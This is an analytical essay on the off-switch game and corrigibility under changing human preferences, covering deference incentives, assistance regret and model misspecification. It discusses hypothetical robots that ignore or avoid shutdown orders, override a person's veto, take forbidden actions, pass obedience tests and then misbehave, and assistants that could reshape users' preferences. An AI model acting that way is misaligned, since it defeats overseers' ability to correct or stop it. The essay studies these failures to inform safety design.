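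They illustrate the point with two options, such as two designs for a web page. The average reward of each is the sum of a common component, which shifts quickly and affects both designs equally, and an individual component, which shifts slowly. The rewards are extremely volatile, but the common component cancels out when the learner compares the designs. In the run they plot, the better design changes only five times in 1,000 periods. When they simulated several learning algorithms, performance depended heavily on the speed of the individual changes and almost not at all on the speed of the common ones.

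The paper's main theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is the average reward it loses by not knowing the current state. The bound depends on the entropy rate of the best option, which is how much new information someone would need each period to track which option is best. This can be far less than the information needed to track the state itself.

In the off-switch model, the average Δ for a rational human equals the regret of a robot that decides alone. Shutting down is always worth 0, so the best option changes only when θ changes sign. Under mean reversion with ρ = 0.99, θ changes sign about 45 times in every 1,000 rounds, indefinitely. Under a random walk, the proportion of rounds with a sign change keeps shrinking. Min and Russo also interpret the entropy rate as how much an observer who sees the state would have to tell the decision-maker. A human with a veto is such an observer,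 and she has less to tell the robot when her verdict changes less often.

### When asking has a cost

Work on robots that request help usually assigns a penalty to each request. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an exploring robot with a reward that penalizes ineffective or unnecessary alerts. *REALM* (2025) values each kind of human assistance by weighing the uncertainty it would remove against the input it requires from the person.

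Let each question reduce the pair's payoff by c. With V = 1, ρ = 0.99 and r = 1, a robot that asks in every round gains 0.029 − c per round compared with one that never asks, so the benefit disappears when c reaches about 0.03. The robot does better if it asks only when Δ at the current estimate exceeds c. It then asks in about 47 per cent of rounds if c = 0.01, 24 per cent if c = 0.05 and 10 per cent if c = 0.1. If c is above about 0.15, it never asks, because her decision adds at most that much to the payoff, when μ = 0.

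If c = 0.05, a robot that always asks leaves the pair 0.021 worse off per round than one that never asks, while a robot that asks selectively leaves them about 0.010 better off. But selective deference is a weaker safeguard, because the robot itself judges which decisions are close, and the person never sees the ones it considers clear.

These proportions stay constant under mean reversion but decline under a random walk, even though the floor stays the same. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.01, the robot asks in about 27 per cent of rounds after 100 rounds, 12 per cent after 1,000 and 4 per cent after 10,000. Asking every time stops being worthwhile after about 350 rounds.

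Drift encourages deference more when the robot gets evidence only by asking. Suppose the robot is tracking a preference that follows a random walk, and its latest estimate is μ = 1. Its variance rises by 0.01 in every round in which it doesn't ask. After about 24 rounds, Δ has risen from almost nothing to 0.01, and a question that lowers utility by 0.01 is worth asking again. If θ were fixed, the robot would have no such reason to check back, because its uncertainty would not grow between questions. Drift therefore gives an agent a good reason to consult the person periodically if it sees little of her between decisions, but less reason if it watches her all day.

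### When the human makes mistakes

A person's veto helps only if it is accurate enough to improve on the robot's own judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person's mistakes by adding random noise to the value she sees in each option and having her pick the higher. In the present model, she allows the action if θ_t plus an error with variance s² is positive. For the noisily rational human of the off-switch game, s² = π²β²/3, where π is the usual constant, about 3.14.

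An error of size ε changes her decision only if θ lies within ε of zero on the wrong side. When V is large, averaging the loss over such cases gives about s²/(2√(2πV)). The benefit of consulting a perfect human is about M/(2√(2πV)), so asking in every round is worthwhile only if

s² < M.

She helps only if her judgement is more accurate than the robot's estimate. Under the random walk with M = 0.105, this requires β to be below about 0.18. Both sides of the comparison shrink together as V grows, so how far the preference has drifted affects how much she helps but not whether she helps.

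For the mean-reverting case with V = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the limit, found by numerical integration, is β = 0.23. The fairly reliable person from the one-round game, with β = 0.25, is just over this limit. The pair would lose about 0.005 per round if she decided every case. She is still worth asking when the robot's estimate is within about 0.28 of zero, which happens in about 24 per cent of rounds. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, a robot whose estimate is exactly zero should wait for any noisily rational human, because it has no preference of its own that she could wrongly overrule.

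If θ were fixed, M would keep falling, and the range of estimates for which this person was worth asking would shrink to nothing. Drift stops the range from shrinking, but it doesn't make her more reliable, so the robot still overrides her in the other three-quarters of rounds if she objects to what it does.

A more awkward difficulty is that the calculations for a rational human assume her veto has no noise, although the robot's signals have noise of variance 1. If her veto were as noisy as her other behaviour, then s² = r, and under a random walk the condition s² < M would reduce to r < 2q. To meet it, her preferences would have to change from one round to the next by about as much as her judgement errs. In the mean-reverting example, always deferring to such a person would lose 0.088 per round.

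The argument from drift therefore works only if people are much better at deciding whether to allow an action than at revealing their preferences in other ways. Sometimes they are. Losey and O'Malley attribute much of the noise in people's corrections to the difficulty of guiding a robot arm with many joints. A person who cannot push the arm along the right path may still know that she doesn't want it to carry coffee over her laptop. But if a plan has remote or technical consequences, her everyday behaviour may well be a better guide to what she wants than her verdict on the plan.

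### Rare, sudden changes

Preferences can also change suddenly. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes a normally cooperative driver who becomes aggressive after another car cuts in. He models such a person as switching randomly between several modes, each with its own reward function, with probabilities that the robot has to learn. A method that assumes a single fixed reward treats the switch as noise in the person's answers. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot helps a partner who may change goals mid-task, such as a pedestrian who decides to go somewhere else. When the partner's behaviour suggests a switch, the robot updates its belief about the goal and adjusts its help.

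To compare jumps with gradual drift, suppose that in each round θ has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and otherwise stays fixed. The correlation between the person's preferences at any two times is then the same as under gradual drift with ρ = 0.99. But if the robot notices every jump immediately, the average Δ is only 0.012, compared with 0.029 under gradual drift. About 70 per cent of that incentive falls within the ten rounds starting with each jump, which make up less than a tenth of all rounds. The robot asks many questions after each change, then learns the new preference almost as if it were permanent. We should expect this pattern if, as *PEARL* argues, people change rapidly for a while and then settle.

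A robot that has to discover the jumps for itself has more reason to ask, and its incentive Δ never falls below about 0.004. However good an action has looked so far, there is a 1 per cent chance that the person's preference has just been replaced, in which case her veto is worth about 0.4 on average. Gradual drift at the same floor of 0.141 gives an incentive of only 0.0004 when μ = 1, and effectively none when μ = 3, because a normal belief gives almost no probability to a large change in a single round.

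The possibility of a sudden reversal can therefore preserve a little deference even in cases that look clear, which gradual drift cannot do. But the incentive to defer is proportional to the probability of a jump, and it disappears if the penalty for asking a question exceeds 0.004. It also depends on the robot still taking the possibility of a jump seriously after a long period without change.

In Bıyık's driving model, the probability that a person's preferences jump to a new mode depends partly on what the person has just experienced. That experience may include the robot's own driving, so the robot may influence the jumps.

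### When only some preferences drift

Some of a person's preferences are far more stable than others. Drift in one does not make the robot defer about another, because it keeps a separate variance for each weight. Suppose the user of the coffee robot will always mind the cup passing over her laptop, but her feelings about the table drift. After 1,000 clean signals about each, with the figures used above, the variance is 0.001 for the laptop and 0.141 for the table. In equally close calls, her judgement is worth 0.013 for a decision about the laptop and 0.15 for one about the table.

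This separation depends on the robot being able to tell which preference a signal reflects. Losey and O'Malley note that when the table is next to the laptop, a push away from the laptop may teach the robot to avoid both. If every signal in the example reflected only the sum of the two weights, the drifting weight would act as slowly changing noise that obscured the fixed one. The robot would learn about the laptop about 200 times more slowly in the long run. After 1,000 signals, its variance for the laptop would still be roughly 0.15, and it would keep deferring about a preference that had never changed.

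The robot could avoid much of this confusion by seeking better evidence. Losey and O'Malley's robot can choose its starting position or a virtual scene to make the user's next correction as informative as possible, and it favours scenes involving the preference it understands least. Once it had separated the two weights, it would soon stop asking about the laptop.

The preferences that matter most for an off switch are probably among the stable ones. People's tastes in food, music and household routines change all the time, but hardly anyone comes to want to be injured or robbed. In the model, stable preferences like these have a small q and an average far from zero, and for both reasons drift contributes almost nothing to Δ. If a robot has misunderstood one of these stable preferences, its continuing uncertainty about a changing one, such as the person's taste in coffee, gives it no reason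 to let her stop it.

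## A repeated assistance game in which preferences change every round

In the model of drift on its own, the robot can track the person's preference because the preference usually changes only a little between rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), study a game in which the preference may change completely from one round to the next. They assume nothing about the pattern of change, so past preferences may not help the assistant predict the current one. The assistant can still learn how to respond to the person's signals.

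### The online assistance game

Before play begins, nature (game theorists' name for whatever the players do not control) fixes a sequence of preferences θ_1, …, θ_T from a finite set. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The human sees θ_t and chooses an action.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not θ_t, and chooses a response.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the action, the response and θ_t.

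The assistant sees the reward but cannot work out what a different response would have earned. The human can, because she knows θ_t.

Suppose a person wants coffee, tea or juice each morning, and can leave either a cup or a glass on the counter. Her assistant then makes one drink. The reward is 1 if it is the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. The cup and the glass mean nothing to the assistant at first, so she and the assistant have to develop a code. With only two signals, the code cannot distinguish all three drinks.

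A code consists of two policies. The human's policy π_H assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy π_A assigns a response to each human action. The example has 8 policies for the human and 9 for the assistant, for a total of 72 joint policies.

### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues judge the pair by their assistance regret, which compares what they earned with what the best fixed joint policy would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

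R_T = α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ (reward received in round t).

Both sums run over all T rounds, and the maximum is over all joint policies. The number α is the fraction of the best policy's reward that the pair try to match. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, and the pair eventually earn at least that fraction.

If the person wants coffee on 60 per cent of mornings, and tea and juice on 20 per cent each, the best joint policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For example, one signal can mean coffee and the other tea, with no signal for juice.

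The paper's algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Their regret is of order T^(3/4), but it falls to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the human and the assistant agree before they start on how to announce new codes. Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds without this agreement and about 4 times as many with it.

### How the pair learn a code

The human plans as if she controlled both players. She works out a good joint policy from the preferences she has had so far and plays her half of it. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each human action. When she leaves the cup out, it consults only its record for the cup, makes a drink and updates that record with the reward. It needs no model of her preferences or of how they change.

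Whenever the human revises the code, the assistant has to relearn its half of the code. She therefore uses a planning method that changes policy only about √T times, and the assistant uses a learning method that adapts quickly to changes. Learning p successive codes adds regret of order √(pT), so setting p to √T gives the T^(3/4) in the main result.

The method that achieves the faster rate avoids most of this relearning. Before the first round, the two players agree on a random string of human actions and a way of spelling out assistant policies. To change the code, the human plays the string and then spells out the new policy. With 10,000 rounds, ten human actions and ten responses, the string is 8 actions long and the policy takes another 10, so each change takes 18 rounds. Ordinary play has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever producing the string by accident.

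This is demanding for the human, who must always know what she wants and follow an elaborate planning algorithm. The assistant must also see the reward in every round, which a real household robot could only infer from her reactions. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) prove that a helper that sees only the other player's actions, not the reward, still converges to optimal policies under certain mathematical conditions. However, their helper has to optimize one unknown objective, not a new one in every round.

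### Why the guarantee stops at 63 per cent

Listing 72 joint policies is easy, but a game with 20 preferences, ten human actions and ten responses has 10³⁰ of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than 1 − 1/e in every game unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

The proof uses the maximum coverage problem. Suppose the human has k signals and each response satisfies some of her possible preferences. The assistant can give only one response to each signal, so the pair must find the k responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. If the pair could learn to do better than that in the game, one could beat Feige's bound by letting them play with randomly drawn preferences.

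The number comes from diminishing returns. If we pick k responses one at a time, always taking the one that satisfies the most preferences not yet covered, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/e. The paper's algorithm uses diminishing returns in a more general way that also works when the human's action affects the reward directly.

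For the person with three drinks, the guaranteed success rate is 63 per cent of the best policy's 80 per cent, or about 51 per cent. An assistant that ignored the counter and always made coffee would succeed on 60 per cent of mornings, so it would satisfy the guarantee without using her signals.

A stronger guarantee is possible in a game this small. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) presents algorithms for choosing repeatedly among n options that keep both the regret and the number of switches to order √(T log n). If the human used one of these to choose among the 72 joint policies, the regret would still be of order T^(3/4), but it would be measured against everything the best policy earns. By that measure, always making coffee would fall short by 20 percentage points. This guarantee combines results from the two papers and appears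 in neither.

### How relying on signals resembles deference

When θ is fixed, an assistant eventually learns what the person wants and no longer needs her signals. When her preferences change every round, the signals can remain useful indefinitely. In the example, using them well raises the success rate from 60 to 80 per cent, a gain of 0.2 per morning that does not shrink over time. This gain corresponds roughly to the deference incentive Δ, because it compares relying on the person with the best single response the assistant could make without her. The gain persists even if the assistant learns everything it can, because each morning there is a new fact that only she knows.

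But the gain depends on preferences changing too fast for the assistant to anticipate them. Suppose the person wants the same drink for a month at a time. An assistant could ignore the counter, repeat whatever earned a reward the day before, and try the other drinks after a failure. It would make about one or two mistakes a month and succeed about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the best fixed code. The paper's benchmark leaves out such assistants because it includes only policies that respond to the human's current action alone. When preferences change slowly, an assistant can therefore have low regret while ignoring what the person tells it, even though its uncertainty never falls below the floor.

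### Why low regret does not establish corrigibility

In the off-switch game, the robot can act without waiting for the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that this choice can be interpreted as evading interruption. In the online game, the human always acts first. The assistant may ignore what she does, but it cannot act before her or prevent her from signalling. It waits because the rules require it to, so its waiting is not evidence about its incentives.

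The game also has no off switch. The human cannot remove the assistant from later rounds, so the assistant never has to choose between obeying an order and remaining able to help later. That choice is central to the objection of fully updated deference.

Designers could add a signal meaning "stop" and a response of doing nothing, but the regret guarantee would not make the assistant obey. The assistant would learn how to respond to "stop" as it does for any other signal, by trying various responses to find out which earns the most reward. Regret also measures total performance. Over a million rounds, regret of order √T allows roughly 1,000 complete failures, and regret of order T^(3/4) allows roughly 32,000. These could include the rounds in which she says stop. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring a stop order in an emergency adds at most 1 to the regret, the same maximum as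 for making the wrong drink.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. An agent can respond to human intervention and still produce bad outcomes, or produce good outcomes on balance without responding to intervention. Low assistance regret is evidence of benefit, so the claim that an agent is corrigible needs a separate argument.

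### Preferences that respond to earlier rounds

All of these guarantees require the preference sequence to be oblivious, meaning it does not depend on what the players do. An oblivious sequence can still follow any pattern of exogenous drift, including random walks, sudden jumps and reversion to an average. In an adaptive sequence, θ_t may depend on what the players did in earlier rounds. For example, a person's preferences are adaptive if she comes to like coffee because her assistant keeps making it or because she keeps asking for it.

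In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in the game with three drinks, no pair of learning algorithms can guarantee low exact regret (α = 1) against every adaptive sequence. Nature knows everything that has happened so far and the probabilities of each player's next actions, but not which actions they will take.

Suppose the person would get coffee more than half the time if she wanted it. Then the assistant must respond to some signal, say the cup, with coffee more than half the time. If the same is true of tea, it must respond to the other signal, the glass, with tea more than half the time. It then makes juice less than half the time in response to either signal, so she would get juice less than half the time if she wanted it. So there is always some drink that she would get at most half the time if she wanted it, and nature makes her want that one.

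The pair therefore succeed on at most half of mornings on average. But at least one of the three drinks is wanted on no more than a third of mornings, so a fixed code for the other two would have succeeded on at least two thirds. The regret over T mornings is therefore at least T/6, and the average shortfall per morning never falls below 1/6. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the bound is T(N − 2)/(2N). If there are fewer signals, nature can use fewer preferences, and the players cannot avoid the problem even if they know which preferences nature will use.

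The theorem concerns exact regret, whereas the paper's algorithms aim for only 63 per cent of the best reward. In the game with three drinks, 63 per cent of two thirds is 42 per cent, which a success rate of one half already exceeds, so the proof does not rule out the weaker guarantee. With five or more preferences and one signal too few, it does, because 63 per cent of four fifths is slightly more than one half. (This extension is a calculation from the paper's bounds.)

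Nature's strategy works because the two players make their random choices independently. If they could secretly agree each morning on a random drink to leave out, the human would get any drink she wanted with probability two thirds, and nature could not exploit them in this way. The string used for the faster rate does not provide this protection, because the players draw it only once. An adaptive nature could even choose preferences that made the human reproduce the string in ordinary play, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she was announcing a new code.

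### Whether the result covers an assistant that shapes preferences

The definition of an adaptive sequence includes every rule by which an assistant's behaviour might change what a person wants, so the paper's positive results do not apply to an assistant with this kind of influence. The impossibility theorem shows only that no pair of algorithms can cope with every adaptive rule. Its proof uses an adversarial rule that selects whichever preference the players serve worst, given their probabilities. A person who gradually acquires a taste for coffee does not change preferences in this way, so the theorem does not show that assistance must fail under ordinary habit formation. It also does not address whether an assistant would want to influence anyone.

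Learning is possible under some milder kinds of influence. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that repeatedly offers a menu of items to someone whose tastes depend on her past choices. If her tastes respond smoothly and she has a long memory, the recommender can achieve regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, without knowing in advance how her choices shape her tastes. Regret is measured against the mixtures of choices that the recommender could bring about whatever her current tastes. However, the rewards belong to the recommender and could be advertising revenue, so low regret doesn't mean that she is getting what she wants.

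Regret itself is also a poor measure once preferences can respond to the pair's actions. It compares the pair's policy with alternatives under the preferences the person actually had, although a different policy might have given her different preferences. Suppose a week of bad drinks put her off all three for good. Every joint policy would then earn nothing, so the pair's regret would stop growing. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can achieve low regret in this way, by making the alternatives score badly.

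"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's losses with those it would have had if it had followed another policy from the start. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every rule that makes losses depend on past actions, since a single early action might determine all later losses. But if the effects of an action disappear after a fixed number of rounds, a learner can repeat each action for longer than that before judging it, and its policy regret then grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. This result is for a single learner, not for a human and an assistant who have to coordinate. Policy regret would also be low for an assistant that brought the person to want only coffee and then made it every morning. This is one reason an assistant might have an incentive to change what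 the person wants.

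## An agent with the wrong model of how preferences change

In the Gaussian drift model, the robot knew how fast θ moved. A real assistant has to rely on its designers' assumptions or its own inferences, and either may be wrong. The deference incentive Δ is an average over the robot's own belief, so drift that the robot does not expect does not increase Δ.

### Slow and fast updating

Suppose a robot has received 1,000 signals of +1 about how much a person values some action, and she then switches to −1. (This example and its figures are not from the literature. The signals contain no actual noise, to keep the arithmetic simple, but the robot assumes noise of variance r = 1.)

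If the robot assumes a fixed θ, it averages all the signals it has received. After n signals of −1, its estimate is about (1,000 − n)/(1,000 + n), so the estimate takes about 1,000 of these signals to turn negative.

If the robot expects drift with q = 0.01, it uses the Kalman filter, and its variance before each signal has settled at the floor, M = 0.105. Each signal then moves its estimate a fraction K = M/(M + r) ≈ 0.095 of the way towards the new value. After n signals of −1 the estimate is −1 + 2(1 − K)^n, which is negative from the seventh signal onwards. If she had kept her old preference for 10,000 rounds, the averaging robot would need about 10,000 signals before its estimate turned negative, and the robot that expects drift would still need seven.

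The two robots also differ in when they consult her. If a question lowers the payoff by 0.01, the robot that expects drift asks after four contrary signals, before its own estimate has changed sign. The averaging robot never asks, even though it takes about 1,000 actions she doesn't want. Its standard deviation is only about 0.022 when its estimate passes through zero, so Δ peaks at 0.009, below the 0.01 threshold for asking.

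A simple check would reveal the problem, because ten signals in a row that fall 2 below the prediction are more than six standard errors from what a fixed θ would produce. But the averaging robot's variance shrinks with each signal no matter how wrong its predictions are, so the robot needs a separate test of its model.

Language-model assistants also tend to act on outdated preferences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 400 scenarios in which a remembered fact about the user was no longer true. The assistants often accepted outdated assumptions in the user's questions. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value after a newer one has replaced it. In open-source models, the researchers could often recover the new value from the model's internal state, so the model had the information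 but failed to select it. In *HorizonBench* (2026), adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in one comparison and 11 in another. The result for the user is similar to that of the averaging robot's failure, although these systems fail differently because they do not calculate a belief about θ.

### Expecting too much change

A designer might respond by making every assistant expect rapid drift. Suppose θ is in fact fixed and the robot assumes q = 0.01. It keeps adjusting its estimate in response to noise, so its average squared error settles at 0.05 instead of falling to 0.001 after 1,000 signals. It also overestimates its error by a factor of about two. If the values of different actions follow a standard normal distribution and a question lowers the payoff by 0.01, this robot asks about 36 per cent of actions. A robot that correctly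 assumed θ was fixed would ask about fewer than 1 per cent.

Old prohibitions may lapse too. Suppose that people value some action at 0.5 on average, but one user firmly forbids it because to her it is worth −2. Her robot assumes that preferences return to the average with ρ = 0.99 and variance V = 1, and it hears nothing more from her about the action. After t rounds its estimate is 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.99^t, which becomes positive after about 160 rounds. Its uncertainty has also grown, so her veto is worth about 0.4 and the robot will ask her first if it can. If it can't reach her, it takes the action she forbade.

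The robot may also mistake a considered instruction for a passing mood. With K = 0.095, a signal keeps half its original weight after seven rounds and a tenth after 23. If someone thinks for months and then tells the robot never to order wine, that instruction loses weight as quickly as a casual remark. Telling the robot that the instruction is especially accurate helps only briefly, because the robot still expects the preference to have changed since. The robot needs to assume slower drift for that particular preference.

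*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much change to expect. In 77 per cent of its 1,554 sustained records of users' engagement with categories of content, people returned to the same category over time, and in 13 per cent their interest faded. Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want, but the figures suggest that an agent would be wrong about most preferences if it assumed they all change at the same fast rate.

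A better model of drift might not stop an assistant from asking too often. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested personal agents on users' preferences about interaction, including whether the agent should ask before it acts. Even agents given the right preference tended to keep their built-in habits.

### What a changed order might mean

Suppose a person has always let her robot mow the lawn, but one day she tells it to stop. She may now prefer long grass, have found a hedgehog's nest, or have pressed the wrong button. If her preference has changed, the robot should obey and stop relying on her earlier permission. If she has found a nest, it should also obey, but her earlier permission will apply again once the nest is empty. If she pressed the wrong button, she would be better off if the robot carried on.

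A Bayesian robot weighs these explanations by how often each occurs. The following example leaves out the nest and uses illustrative numbers that come from no source. In each round, there is a 1 per cent chance that her preference has just changed, half of such changes turn her against mowing, and she gives the wrong order 2 per cent of the time. After one order to stop, the odds are about four to one that she gave the wrong order, so the robot carries on if stopping wrongly and mowing wrongly are equally bad. After a second order in the next round, the odds are about twelve to one that her preference has changed, and the robot stops, though this is too late if the action is irreversible. A robot that assumes a fixed preference gives the possibility of change no weight, so it needs far more orders before it stops.

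Repetition is informative because real changes last and slips usually do not. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, make the general point about any quantity that may drift. Drift and noise both make signals more variable, but drift makes successive signals more alike and noise makes them less alike. Their simulated learner used this difference to estimate both. Without the ability to detect drift, it attributed the extra variability to noise and learned *more slowly* as the real drift became faster. Without the ability to detect noise, it learned faster as the signals became noisier. Human learners show a milder form of the second error. In the experiment reported in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants updated faster when outcomes became noisier, although they should have slowed down.

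Treating drift as noise could also lead an assistant to underestimate how reliable a person is. Suppose the averaging robot estimated r from its record instead of assuming it. After 1,000 signals of +1, it would consider the person perfectly consistent. After another 500 signals of −1, it would put the variance of her errors at 0.89. If it expected her veto to be equally unreliable, it would have less reason to consult her just when she had new preferences to convey.

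People may also change their behaviour because they are still discovering what they like. Giles and Chan (2020) studied this case in simulation in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions give either fruit with equal probability, someone who already knows this has no reason to favour one action, so an observer learns nothing about her taste from her choices. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat an action after getting the fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other, so an observer can infer which fruit she likes.

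An observer can learn from this evidence only if its model of the person is roughly right. In a small grid world with 25 possible sets of preferences, an observer starts by giving the true set a probability of 4 per cent. After watching 181 attempts, an observer that treated a learner as someone with settled behaviour ended barely above 4 per cent, and so did one that treated a demonstrator with settled behaviour as a learner. Modelling a learner as a learner usually helped, even if some details were wrong. For one type of learner, the probability of the true set reached at least 20 per cent under most of the learning rules the observer might assume. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the results do not show how well such models would fit people.

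A person who is still discovering her own tastes keeps a robot uncertain only for a while. Once she has worked out what she likes, her behaviour settles and the robot can learn a fixed θ. A robot that mistakes her learning for drift will keep expecting changes after they have stopped.

### Missing and superfluous features

A robot may also be wrong about what a person could care about. Milli and colleagues tested this in their repeated game, in which θ holds one weight for each feature of an action. When the robot's model lacked some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could then become negative, meaning the human would have done better with a robot that always obeyed. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model and still eventually reached the maximum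 advantage.

An agent that models fewer features has fewer ways to make sense of an order. If a coffee robot has no feature for noise, a user's request for the slower, quieter machine may look like a mistake whatever weights the robot gives to strength, heat and time. With extra features, it can explain more of the user's orders by what the user actually wants. Allowing for drift has a similar effect, because a new order can then reflect a new preference. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards the more complex model, and their reasoning supports allowing for at least some drift even if preferences might turn out to be fixed.

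They also considered a robot that is wrong about β, which describes how often the human errs. If the robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, this error doesn't change its actions, because a wrong β only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number. But it can change the actions of a robot that averages over a full belief, because β affects how much that robot trusts her orders relative to its initial assumptions.

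To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey blindly for the first ten rounds. After each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the ordered action. With the right features, it almost always should. If its choice often differs from the order, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise. However, the test would not detect drift, because an order given after a change of preference still makes sense by itself, and the test ends after the tenth round.

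### Errors that no order can correct

Carey examined mistakes in the reward function itself. In his games the human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot has the correct reward function 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot does not suspect it.

In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The faulty robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the loss of 50 in these cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases add at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

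Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky course but before it does any harm. The faulty robot ignores her. A shutdown order affects its decision only by changing its belief about θ, and it prefers to continue under either value of θ, so no belief about θ would make it stop.

Drift in θ would not help. If θ switched between 0 and 1 in every round, the robot would remain uncertain about it forever and would still never see a reason to shut down.

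A little doubt about the reward function would be enough to make the robot obey a shutdown order. Suppose it considers both values of θ equally likely when the order arrives, and expects a mistaken shutdown order one time in 200. It would obey if it saw even a 0.6 per cent chance that the reward function had the wrong sign (calculated from Carey's payoffs). But the robot's designers would have to anticipate that error, and Carey doubts that they could anticipate every error that matters. Reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will depend on approximations that may contain errors.

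He therefore considers hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The gain disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the human can shut it down, because a faulty robot will avoid it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down achieves nothing, because working robots will shut down too.

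Utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, gives a robot that is shut down exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch has a small downside, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Carey also shows how a robot could pass a test like that of Milli and colleagues and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when it tries to perform either. It would predict the human's orders perfectly throughout the trial period and then do the wrong thing forever, never shutting down if that was the better action.

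Carey's scenarios prove that such failures are possible but not that they are common, and the sign error is an extreme case. Still, they undermine the hope that value learning alone could make a shutdown button work. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or ignore it. In later work with Everitt, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* summarizes, he treats obedience as a separate requirement, under which a shutdown order must lead to shutdown with certainty.

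### When an uncertain agent still does not defer

Even an agent with no programming errors may decline to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons, one about the value of learning and one about misleading signals.

The off-switch argument assumes that free information never hurts the agent. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or whose probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers, may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent that doubts its ability to update correctly can also have reason to avoid evidence, and exact Bayesian updating is so hard to compute that a realistic agent should have some doubt.

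Drift removes none of these reasons and may strengthen them. A robot that doesn't know how fast preferences change may have only a rough range for the probability that its user has changed her mind. It also has to track a changing θ, which gives it more chances to update incorrectly.

Neth's second reason applies even to an ideal Bayesian. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking her is worth 40 on average. Asking her and following her answer is worth 40.5 on average if her answer is always correct. But her answer might mislead Rob, because Rob might mishear her or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability ε, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

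Listening to Alice would still do no harm if Rob could make the final decision. But with ε = 0.02, Rob would book the hotel even if she said no. It values her answer as information but has no reason to let her decide.

Drift does help here if Rob expects it. Suppose there is a probability δ that Alice's taste has reversed, so that a booking once worth v to her is now worth −v. Deferring is then better as long as

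ε < (0.5 + 40δ)/41.

With δ = 0.05, Rob tolerates misleading answers up to 6.1 per cent of the time. Without drift, its tolerance shrinks as it learns: if it believed the value lay between −1 and 99, it would defer only if ε were below about 0.01 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of reversal, the limit stays near 5 per cent however much Rob has learned about her old taste. Roughly speaking, Rob defers as long as reversals are more common than misleading answers. (Neth does not consider drift in this example, and these figures extend his calculation.)

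If Alice's taste reverses 5 per cent of the time but Rob assumes it is fixed, none of this helps her. With ε = 0.02, Rob books without asking, which is worth 36 to her on average, while deferring would have been worth 37.7.

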